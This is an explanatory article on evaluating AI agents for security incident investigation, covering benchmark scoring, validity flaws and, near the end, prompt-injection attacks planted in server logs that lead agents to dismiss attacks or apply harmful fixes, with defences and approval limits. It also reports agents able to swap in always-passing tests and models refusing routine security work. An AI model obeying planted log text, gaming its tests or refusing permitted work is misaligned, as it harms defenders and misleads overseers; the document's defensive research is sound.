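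An agent can reach the right verdict by repeating the alert. If the shop's monitoring reports a login as `mhale` after several failed attempts, an agent could call this an attack and restate the details without opening another log. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this "alert parroting" in *SIR-Bench*, a test developed at Amazon Web Services that scores the verdict separately from new findings. A finding counts as new only if it is absent from the alert, provides independent evidence and requires the agent to use its tools. At the shop, the theft of `staff.csv` would qualify.

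The researchers took 129 patterns from past incidents and replayed them, with variations, in test cloud environments. This produced 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. Five security engineers wrote the answer key, with one engineer labelling each case and another reviewing it.

The researchers' own agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4 per cent of the false alarms, but it reported only 41.9 per cent of the new findings in the answer key. That last figure may be too high, because it equals the result for the best of the four attack categories. Weighting the categories by their number of attacks gives about 34 per cent. The results also show more cases with at least five new findings than with at least three, which is impossible. The detailed numbers are unreliable, but every category shows a wide gap between reaching the right verdict and finding the evidence.

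Part of the gap comes from the logs. The agent identified only 18 per cent of the new findings in attacks that ran malicious files. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to logs that record actions in the cloud account but not programs running on a server.

Even experts would not score 100 per cent. The engineers' lists of new findings overlapped by an average of 81.3 per cent, which is the number of findings on both lists divided by the number of different findings on either. If two lists are equally long, one engineer scored against the other would have a recall of about 90 per cent.

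To match an agent's findings with the answer key, Begimher and colleagues first tried a language model, but people often disagreed with its decisions. SecRespond's judges may have had an easier task because each checkpoint came with written criteria. Begimher and colleagues chose ROUGE-L instead, which compares the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A common version is:

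ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared sequence / total words in both texts

A score above 0.42 counted as a match. The researchers chose this threshold because it agreed with people's decisions most often, 91.3 per cent of the time. Agreement on new reports could be lower, because the threshold was chosen to fit those decisions.

ROUGE-L takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it measures wording. If the answer key contains "the attacker logged in as mhale", the opposite claim, "the attacker never logged in as mhale", shares all six words and scores 2 × 6 / 13, or 0.92. A correct paraphrase, "an intruder gained access to an employee's account", shares none and scores 0.

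For the verdicts, the researchers combine the detection rate *d* with the share of false alarms dismissed, *r*:

F3 = 10 × *d* × *r* / (*d* + 9*r*)

This formula weights catching attacks far more heavily than dismissing false alarms, and the agent scores about 0.94. The paper prints the 9 beside *d*, which would reverse the weights and give 0.75, but its published score of 0.942 fits the version above.

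### Grading the tool calls

A report can contain a correct claim that the agent never checked, so the security software company Elastic grades the agent's tool calls as well as its final answer. It gives every model the same 21 requests about a simulated intrusion, three for each of seven tasks, such as judging an alert or writing a detection rule. Its harness records each tool call with the inputs and results. Software then replaces the models' names with letters so that the judge, either a person or a language model, does not know which company made each model.

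If a task requires a tool call and the model skips it, the answer earns at most 6 out of 10 points, even if it sounds plausible. For example, one task is to get a verdict on a suspicious file from VirusTotal, an online malware-checking service. The file's fingerprint is that of a harmless standard test file that antivirus programs deliberately flag, so the expected answer stays the same. A model that calls the file malicious without looking it up has guessed correctly but gives the defender no evidence. At the shop, the same cap would apply to an agent that gave the size of `staff.csv` without checking the disk.

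When a model writes an automated workflow, Elastic's test harness runs the workflow instead of having a judge decide whether it looks right. Elastic also counts crashes and timeouts separately from poor answers in this test.

In a second test, models receive about 95 alerts from eight separate intrusions and have to group them by intrusion. The judge deducts points for missing or inventing an intrusion, merging two, or splitting one into several. The answer key is valid only if the data contains exactly those eight intrusions. If alerts from the other simulation got into the data, a model could lose points for correctly reporting a ninth intrusion, and the software would show no error.

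A third test measures how well models translate 52 detection rules from another company's system. A complete translation earns 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and a failed one 0. A translation with an incomplete field name gets the same half point as one with a missing filter. A rule without its filter could flag large amounts of harmless activity, so translations from two models with the same score might need very different amounts of correction.

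The results Elastic published in November 2026 also show how averages can mislead. On threat hunting, 36 of 40 commercial models scored 9, so this score hardly helps a buyer choose between them. On alert analysis, scores ranged from 4 to 9. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.10 on the agent tasks and 7.50 on rule translation, but 0.00 on grouping alerts, which reduced its overall score to 5.53. The scale for grouping alerts starts at 1, so the zero may mean the model produced no usable answer. A company that wanted a model only for investigating alerts would learn more from the separate scores.

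Elastic tests the models inside its own product, and its results help promote that product. Hiding the models' names from the judge reduces one source of bias, but the judge might still recognise a model's style. Elastic also does not report comparing the judge's scores with an independent expert's.

### Testing the final state

The best way to test a configuration is to use the server, as a replay test does. Terminal-Bench tests agents' work in a similar way. According to its *Tasks* page, the agent works in a container, a small isolated computing environment, and a test file then checks the final state. The agent passes a task only if every test succeeds, according to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

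Terminal-Bench includes web-server work. Playbooks' *nginx-configuration skill* comes from a folder for a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called `nginx-request-logging`. A separate collection, Harbor's *terminal-bench-pro*, lists a task on configuring Apache's logs. Scale Labs lists security and web configuration among the categories in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Judging by their names, however, the nginx and Apache tasks are about logging, not the replay of attacks and customers' requests that the shop needs.

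A final-state test can give the wrong result if it checks the text of a configuration instead of the server's behaviour. Suppose a test for the shop searches `shop.conf` for the line `deny all;`. It would pass a configuration with `allow all;` directly above that line, even though NGINX applies the first matching rule and would admit everyone. It would also fail a configuration that blocked outsiders correctly in another way. A test that requested `/staff/` from outside the office would give the right result in both cases.

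Similar faults occur in established tests. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 57 per cent of those 28, the instructions and the tests did not match. One task was to make a database query faster, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the same task's instructions also specified a different database language from the one its tests required. Repairing the 28 tasks raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, by about 12 percentage points. The ranking of 19 agents changed little overall, though some moved by up to three places.

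Saving the agents' work makes such faults easier to correct. Terminal-Bench 3.0 copies the agent's files to a separate container for testing, which makes it harder for the agent to interfere with the tests and lets maintainers rescore old work. Version 3.0 also introduced version numbers that show whether a change requires rescoring or a new run. According to the announcement of version 4.0, maintainers only need to rescore the saved work after correcting a test that was too strict, but the agents have to repeat the task if the instructions or the time limit change.

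### Two configurations for the shop

Suppose two agents repair the shop's server, and a tester replays four attacks and 200 normal requests against each agent's configuration. The attacks are the double-encoded request for `staff.csv`, the product request with `OR 1=1`, the script upload from outside the office and the call to `badge.php`. The first agent's strict configuration blocks all four attacks but also 30 normal requests. The second agent's mild configuration blocks three attacks and no normal requests.

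| Scoring rule | Strict | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks blocked | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Share of normal requests allowed | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Average of these two shares | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| F3, as in SIR-Bench | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| F1 for blocked requests | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |

The strict configuration wins under two of the combined rules, the mild one wins under F1, and the all-or-nothing rule cannot tell them apart. The weights decide the winner:

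score = *w* × share of attacks blocked + (1 − *w*) × share of normal requests allowed

The two configurations are equal when *w* is 0.375. Above that, the strict one wins.

F1 also depends on the mix of requests. The strict configuration's precision is only 4/34 because the test contains so few attacks. If the tester sent each attack 50 times, the strict configuration's F1 would rise to 0.93 and the mild one's would stay at 0.86, which would reverse their ranking without any change to either server.

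SIR-Bench's weights suit its task, where a false alarm mainly wastes some of an analyst's time. At the shop, blocking a normal request can lose a sale. If 15 per cent of requests failed independently of one another, about 80 per cent of customers who made ten requests would see at least one error. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on certain pages, which could be worse if one of them were the checkout.

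The scores also don't depend on which attack the mild configuration let through. If it was the injection, the shop would probably be safe, because the application ignored the injected text on 14 September. If it was the call to `badge.php`, the attacker could still run commands on the server.

The evaluator can prevent a good average from hiding such a failure by setting minimum conditions before calculating a score:

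- Nobody can use the download page to read `staff.csv`, upload a script from outside the office or run `badge.php`.
- A test customer can log in and place an order, and an employee can upload a photograph.
- The server blocks fewer than 1 per cent of normal requests.

A configuration that fails any condition gets zero, and the weighted score ranks the others. Without these conditions, a server that refused every request would score 0.50 under equal weights. The strict configuration fails the third condition, and the mild one fails the first unless the attack it missed was the injection.

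Even then, 200 normal requests are too few to confirm the third condition at 95 per cent confidence. The tester would need to send about 300 and have none blocked.

A fixed deduction is fairer than a zero for minor faults. If a repair broke only the page that lists old catalogues, for example, the shop could keep selling while someone corrected the page. The evaluator should set these deductions before seeing the results and publish the raw counts, so that a shop with different priorities can apply its own weights.

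## Checking that a benchmark measures the skill

Even a careful scoring rule is misleading if an agent can solve the task without the skill the task is meant to test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill. Outcome validity means that the agent passes if and only if it has solved the task.

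Zhu and colleagues turned these requirements into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used agent benchmarks, mostly in programming and computer use. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten lacked some of the information readers need to interpret the results.

One of the ten, τ-bench, includes airline customer service tasks. In 38 per cent of them, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38 per cent, more than the 35 per cent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

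The team also repaired CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. One kind of database injection uses the command `SLEEP` to make the database pause. The test counted an attack as successful if that word appeared in the database log, whether or not the command ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another task, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server directly. The researchers noticed this flaw because agents always passed the task. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

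### Answers an agent can find or remember

SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its test files in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The agent needed the password to read the files, but it could list and replace them without it. It could therefore swap in a test that always passes and score 100 per cent without doing the work.

A security test can leak its answers more simply. If the shop's logs were in a folder called `webshell_mhale`, the name would give an agent the account and the type of attack before it opened a file. A leftover column of labels would be just as revealing. An evaluator can check for such leaks by giving a model only the file names and column headings and seeing whether it does better than guessing. Reading the records of successful runs can reveal other shortcuts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) does this for 240 attack challenges,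 using two models from different companies.

A model may also remember an attack from its training data. In SecRespond, the 23 models averaged 85 per cent on detection for the Log4j server, against 67 per cent across all the servers. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the fame of the Log4j flaw. But the attack was also one of the simpler ones, with a single way in and persistence mechanisms that had set off alerts, so the comparison cannot show how much memory helped.

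Evaluators can check for memorised answers by asking the questions without the logs, which exposed such answers in the Splunk competition. They can also change the names, addresses and times and run the test again. An analyst quoted in TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense* says the Cyber Defense Benchmark varies such details to prevent memorisation. Changing the details is less effective if the model has memorised how the attack works. In that case, evaluators need attacks from after the model's training.

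### Harmless servers and ordinary activity

All ten servers in SecRespond had been broken into. An agent that always reported an intrusion would therefore be right every time about whether one had happened, though it would still lose points on the details. The test cannot measure how often an agent would report an intrusion on an uncompromised server.

Researchers can check a benchmark by scoring a program that always gives the same answer, like the do-nothing agent in τ-bench. If the program does well, the benchmark needs harmless cases. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of each server before attacking it, so they could easily add ten healthy servers.

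A test is also easier when its logs contain too little ordinary activity. In DiagChain, GPT-5.5 missed much more of the evidence in the raw logs than in the clean ones. An evaluator can run the same attack with increasing amounts of ordinary activity and see whether the score keeps falling. The ordinary activity should come from a server in real use, because simulated customers may behave too regularly.

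### Gaps in the answer key

An incomplete answer key can make a wrong answer look right. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair software, but some wrong repairs pass its tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that these errors made 24 per cent of the top 50 places in the benchmark's ranking incorrect. In an investigation, an incomplete key is also likely to make correct findings look wrong. For example, if the key for the shop left out the failed injection, a correct report of it would count as a false alarm.

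Two experts who write keys independently can estimate how much both have missed:

estimated total = items on the first list × items on the second list / items on both

If one expert lists 20 findings, another lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. Their combined list has 23, so one finding is probably still missing. The true total may be higher, because experts tend to overlook the same obscure traces.

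Answer keys can also become outdated. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. This lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. A test built on saved logs avoids this problem.

### Tests written by a vendor

Alibaba, which helped build SecRespond, also makes the Qwen models it tests. Qwen3.7 Max came third on detection, behind two Claude models, so the ranking shows no obvious favouritism. A vendor can also influence a result less directly, by choosing tasks that suit its product or reporting the most striking figure.

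A model's score on Simbian's test can look very different depending on which figure is reported. Security Today (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found an average of 46 per cent of the evidence per ATT&CK tactic, ranging from 25 per cent on Collection to 63 per cent on its best tactic. Black Hat MEA reports that the same model found 4.5 per cent of malicious events. The two figures probably count different things, because a model that found at least a quarter of the events for every tactic could not have found only 4.5 per cent overall.

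The best check is for an outsider to repeat the test with the published data and code. The outsider should also run the vendor's product on cases the vendor has never seen.

### Harness, prompt, budget and refusals

Even a valid test measures a model under particular conditions. Matching the model with the right harness can matter as much as the choice of model. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports differences of up to 2.6 times between combinations of model and harness. Prompts matter too, as AuditBench's results with a more specific prompt showed.

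Spending limits can also decide the result. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* counts any attempt that costs more than $3 as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about six times that much per run in the larger trial of the Cyber Defense Benchmark, so most of its runs would probably have failed under that limit. An evaluator can check for this by running the test with several budgets and publishing all the scores.

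Some models refuse security work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt on the SecRespond server that a malicious software package had infected, and Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine servers.

| Claude Opus 4.7's average | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Nine servers, leaving out the refusal | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Ten servers, counting the refusal as zero | 71.1% | 59.2% |

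Counting the refusal as zero would drop the model from first place to eighth on detection. That lower average is more useful to a defender who has only this model, while the average that leaves out the refusal is more useful to one who can switch to another model. To compare skill fairly, both models must be scored on the same nine servers. On these, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.9 per cent on detection and 57.6 per cent on planning, so the newer model still leads.

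According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some security tasks and pass others to Claude Opus 4.8. CSO reports that Rob T. Lee of SANS saw this happen with routine incident-response and forensic work in early tests. A switch between models can be harder to see than a refusal, so a score for Fable 5 may partly measure Opus 4.8 unless the evaluator records which model answered each request.

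Access can also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the launch version would help with code review and patching but refuse to write working exploits. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards within weeks for defensive work such as malware analysis. Evaluators should therefore publish the date and type of access along with the model's name.

### Five successes out of five

All five models in AuditBench flagged every one of the five OpTC attacks. Leaving aside that test's lenient scoring, five successes in five cases are weak evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of five successes is *p*^5. The usual 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent on each side, so its lower end is where

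*p*^5 = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

A model that succeeds only 48 per cent of the time could therefore produce this result. An evaluator interested only in the lower limit can use 0.05 instead, which gives 55 per cent. More cases narrow the range:

| Cases, all solved | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 80 | 95% |
| 368 | 99% |

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. If two equally good models try five cases each and solve eight of the ten in total, there is a 44 per cent chance that one solved all five and the other only three.

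Having more scored items doesn't always make a benchmark's results more reliable. SecRespond has 280 checkpoints, but those on one server depend on the same attack, so an agent that misses how the attacker got in may lose points on several. It is safer to treat each server as one case. On the nine servers that both models completed, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on detection by an average of 1.1 points, but the difference ranged from 17.9 points behind to 12.2 ahead. The 95 per cent interval calculated from these nine differences is about −5 to +7 points. On planning, the average lead was 8.1 points, with an interval of about −2 to +18. Opus 4.7 probably writes better plans, but nine servers are too few to be sure.

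Repeating a run on the same server shows how consistent the agent is, but it doesn't replace testing the agent on a new server. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many servers.

### SentinelOne's criticism of four benchmarks

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reviewed four tests and concluded that none measures what matters to defenders. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* makes these main objections:

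| Test | What the model does | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Microsoft | Queries logs to answer questions | One fictional company, tidy tables and eight known attacks |
| CyberSOCEval, Meta | Answers multiple-choice questions about malware records and 45 threat reports | The model never decides what to investigate |
| CTIBench, Rochester Institute of Technology | Answers questions, rates software flaws and names likely attackers | Single questions with fixed answers, as in a certification exam |
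| CyberSecEval 3, Meta | Takes part in tests of phishing, automated attacks and unsafe code | Measures the risks of a model, not its help to a defender |

All four benchmarks divide security work into separate questions, so someone has already decided what to ask and often which evidence to provide. At the shop, the question "Which account did the attacker take over?" would reveal that the attacker had taken one over. A defender has to discover that first, and also decide which alerts to ignore and when to ask a colleague. None of the benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect, contain or repair an intrusion.

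SentinelLABS also objects to the statistics. Many results come from a single run, and *ExCyTIn-Bench* gives no confidence intervals. CyberSOCEval does better, giving both intervals and a baseline for guessing. The models it tested chose exactly the right set of answers for about 15 to 30 per cent of the malware questions. Guessing would get 0.63 per cent, so the models were clearly using the evidence.

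SentinelOne's summary overstates one objection when it says that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models. According to its detailed review, CyberSOCEval uses language models to write the questions and ordinary software to score the answers. A model that writes questions can still introduce bias, but it cannot favour a particular answer during scoring. SentinelOne also sells security software, so it has an interest in how buyers judge AI products.

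Newer tests address several of the objections. The Cyber Defense Benchmark and CyberClear give the agent raw logs and no guiding question. SIR-Bench includes false alarms, and SecRespond requires a full investigation and a repair plan. SecRespond also uses judges from three companies and compares their scores with an expert's.

The objection about real work still largely holds. SecRespond's agents examine a saved disk, so nothing changes while they work and no new alert interrupts them. The recovery tests by Hammar, Gao and their colleagues do measure the length of a recovery, but only by counting steps in recorded incidents. A stronger test would put two groups of defenders through the same live exercise, give only one group an agent, and compare how long each took to contain the attack and how much damage remained.

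### Security knowledge and practical performance

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, built CAIBench from several existing tests and some of their own. It covers security knowledge, privacy, individual hacking challenges, simulated networks, and matches in which AI teams attack each other's servers while defending their own. The researchers report success rates of about 70 per cent on the knowledge tests but only 20 to 40 per cent in the matches.

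| Model | Knowledge (CyberMetric) | Basic challenges | Harder challenges (Cybench) | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 45% | 10% | – |

The four models score within two points of each other on the knowledge test, but alias1 solved three times as many of the harder challenges as Qwen3-32B. A test like this is therefore a poor way to choose a model for practical work.

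The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Guessing can raise a model's multiple-choice score but is very unlikely to get it into a server. The 20 to 40 per cent is the share of matches a model won, and between 40 and 50 per cent were draws. These shares depend on the opponents, so they could stay the same even if every model became twice as good.

The matches also reward attack more than defence. A team earns 100 points for breaking into an ordinary account on the other server, 200 for the administrator account, and 13 per round for keeping its own service running. If each of the 20 one-minute checks counts as a round, a perfect defence earns 260 points, less than the 300 for one complete attack. A win therefore doesn't show that a model can investigate or repair a server.

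The models tested include the company's own, alias0 and alias1. The company also compared complete agents, including its own, but on only two of the ten servers, both rated very easy, which is too little evidence for choosing a product.

### How quickly results age

By December 2026, most of the published results on defence were for models that had newer successors:

| Test | Published | Some of the newest models in it |
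|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| SecRespond | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| DiagChain | August 2026 | GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 |
| CyberClear | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| LEGION | November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.7 |

Newer models would probably score higher on most of these tests, but the gain is hard to predict. In SecRespond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14 points higher on detection than DeepSeek V3.2, but Kimi K2.6 scored almost 8 points lower on planning than Kimi K2.5.

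AI agents' attack skills have improved quickly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network Britain's AI Security Institute had built. Progress in attack does not guarantee equal progress in defence, so old defensive scores need to be checked with new tests.

### Defensive tests of current models

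The security results that AI companies highlight are mostly about attack. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarises results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, which test finding or exploiting software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27 to 59 per cent and that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws. These skills help a defender find weaknesses before an attacker does, but the tests do not measure whether an agent can work out what happened in a past intrusion.

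Several companies have published defensive comparisons. Elastic's results from November include Claude Fable 5.1. GreyNoise, which sells information about network threats, tested 46 models on detecting malicious traffic and files and on reconstructing attacks. *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026) covers another index, which appeared in September.

The broadest test of current models is from the network company Cisco. Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, announced it on 2 December as an open benchmark for attack, defence and the repair of software flaws. As Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports, it has 1,294 tasks and results for 28 models:

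| Part of the test | Size | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 850 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Attacks on vulnerable systems | 229 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Incident investigation | 37 cases, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repair of software flaws | 178 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

Seven of the eight best models at investigation have no attack scores. According to 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), which dates the results to 10 November, some models refused the attack tasks. A missing score therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at attacking.

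The investigation score of 76.6 per cent is less certain than it would be if its 325 questions were independent. In that case, the 95 per cent interval would be about 5 points either way. If the answers within each case were either all right or all wrong, there would in effect be only 37 results, and the interval would be about 14 points either way. The actual margin is probably between the two.

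The best models answered only 64.3 per cent of the questions about finding threats in Windows records. The investigations also cover phishing and Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing network accounts. A high score would therefore be only indirect evidence that a model could reconstruct the attack on the shop from its access and login logs.

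## Using an agent's findings on a live server

An agent's wrong answer on a live server can shut out customers or leave an attacker in place, whereas in a benchmark it only lowers the score. Attackers can cause such mistakes on purpose, because they write part of what the agent reads.

### Misleading text in the logs

The shop's attacker chose the requested addresses, the browser's self-reported name and the account names in the login form. Any of these can contain a sentence meant for a language model. The attacker doesn't need access to the server to plant one, because the server logs failed requests too.

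In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text works. They generated log entries for attacks such as injection and path traversal, added misleading text to one field of each, and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested 48 combinations of text, task and defence, each with 120 malicious entries.

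Plain commands to ignore the evidence never worked on the labelling task. False claims of authority made the model label 68 per cent of the malicious entries harmless. Text that imitated the log's layout did the most damage to summaries. With this text present, 96 per cent of summaries left out the attack, played it down or wrongly dismissed it. Few of these faulty summaries contained an explicit "harmless" label, so software that searched for one would have missed most of them.

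The defences were marking log fields as untrusted data, removing suspicious phrases, and restricting the model to a few fixed answers. The strongest defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent. This average understates the risk because it includes kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would avoid. Even with fixed answers, text that imitated the log's layout spoiled 38 per cent of the summaries.

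Newer models resist misleading text better, but not completely. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company and had a second model play an attacker who could revise the text after each verdict. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 attacks when there was no misleading text, and 4 of the other 24 after the attacker's first attempt. Three more attempts produced no further dismissals. A smaller Gemini model dismissed 15 of 27 within eight attempts. The successful texts gave ordinary explanations for the activity, such as approved maintenance, and contained no commands.

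### Text that suggests a harmful repair

The danger is greater when the agent also makes repairs. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that diagnose faults in web applications. They sent requests that caused errors and wrote a false but plausible explanation into the logs, along with a harmful fix, such as weakening a security setting. The agents proposed or carried out the harmful fix in 90 per cent of 180 trials. Ten ordinary injected commands, each tried three times, never worked. Three existing detectors for injected commands did not reliably stop the plausible explanations. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

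The researchers' defence removes the text that outsiders can write. Before the agent goes into service, software sends a marker word through the application's forms and addresses and notes where the word appears in the logs. After that, it replaces any text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User 12". The defence stopped every attack in the test and had little effect on the agents' ability to find faults.

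An investigator of a break-in cannot simply copy this defence, because the text that outsiders write is often the evidence. Masking the requested URLs in the shop's logs would hide both path traversal requests. The shop could instead have one agent read the raw logs, with no power to change anything. Fixed software would then check the agent's findings against the log lines and pass on only the line numbers, addresses and accounts.

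Another option is a general filter. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested one that used a language model to screen all input to and output from the main model. Detection of malicious text rose from 25 to 94.5 per cent, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines, but the median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. All 200 malicious texts came from general collections of attempts to make models misbehave, so the test is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch plausible false explanations.

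### How an automatic change does harm

If the shop's logs contained only a reverse proxy's address, an agent that blocked that address as the attacker's would block every customer. An attacker could also get the payment provider blocked by forging its address in an X-Forwarded-For header, if the server trusted that header.

**Locking out administrators.** If an agent disables accounts after wrong passwords, an attacker can enter wrong passwords on purpose to lock people out, including the administrators who would repair the server. A limit on failed logins per account has the same weakness.

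Deleting `badge.php` before copying it would destroy the proof that it could run commands. Restarting the server would erase the list of running programs and open connections, which might be the only trace of what the script started.

Koutidis and colleagues limit such damage by having the model pick from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, instead of writing commands. The model also supplies the target. Software checks the target's format, builds the command and limits how often an action can repeat.

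In a live test with 54 simulated alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. Every action needed approval, and none ran. All 36 proposals on password guessing were correct. On 14 alerts about an attacker running commands, its only proposal was to stop a program, and it took the target from the wrong field. On 14 alerts about a stolen account, it proposed four times to block the attacker's address but never proposed disabling the account.

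The format check would have rejected the wrong program but accepted the four address blocks, because they were valid commands. At the shop, blocking an address would still let the attacker log in as `mhale` from another one.

### What an agent may do alone

Waiting for approval is also risky. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that AI has greatly shortened the time attackers need once they are inside.

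Canale compared the two approaches on 73 simulated attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and made 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, a confident "malicious" verdict isolated the account or machine at once, and a "benign" verdict closed the alert. The automatic version cut the median to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but contained only 17 attacks. Of its 16 actions a day, 2 hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident.

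The medians cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show that automation contained the same attack three times as fast. Some of the losses came from alerts that the model wrongly closed. A team could therefore let an agent contain some attacks immediately but have a person read the alerts it would dismiss.

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, argues that the power to block systems, remove employees' access or close a case needs tighter limits than the power to investigate. For the shop, the limits could look like this:

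| Action | Who decides | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and copy files to another machine | The agent | Nothing to undo |
| Block one outside address for an hour | The agent, unless the address is on a protected list | The block expires |
| Stop NGINX from serving `badge.php` | The agent, after copying the file | Remove the rule |
| Disable the `mhale` account | The person on call | Enable it again |
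| Change `shop.conf` or a WAF rule | An administrator, after a replay test | Restore the old setting |
| Isolate the server | The owner or a deputy | Reconnect it, though the lost sales are gone |
| Delete files or rebuild the server | An administrator, after checking the copies | Possible only from the copies |
| Close the investigation | The person in charge of it | Reopen it, if the logs still exist |

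The protected list would include the proxy, the office and the payment provider. Whoever approves an action should see the exact command, its target and the log lines that prompted it. Any change to the command should require a new approval. If nobody answers, the agent should do nothing.

### Recording a change so that someone can undo it

For each change, the harness should record the time, the evidence, the exact command, the reason, the person who approved it and the result. It should also save the old setting and hashes of the file before and after the change. It should store this record on another machine, where an attacker on the server cannot alter it.

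Long investigations produce too much text to record in full. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full data. It also describes a system that splits diagnosis into four logged stages, so people can find the stage that went wrong, correct it and rerun from there.

The second hash prevents a common accident, in which undoing the agent's change also erases someone's later edit. Suppose an agent changes the login limit in `shop.conf` at 14:00 and an administrator replaces the certificate path at 15:00. Restoring the agent's saved copy at 16:00 would undo both changes. If the file's current hash differs from the one recorded at 14:00, the software should stop and let a person reverse only the login limit change.

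Changes that could lock out administrators also need a timer. The server can restore the old setting after ten minutes unless an administrator opens a new connection and confirms that it works.

### Whether reviewers notice a wrong verdict

Approval helps only if the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes. Antipov reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the AI. The figure probably comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

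In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and knew that about 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent. The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono reversed two verdicts in each set of 25 and wrote plausible reasons for the new verdicts.

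| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong with the agent | Analysts wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

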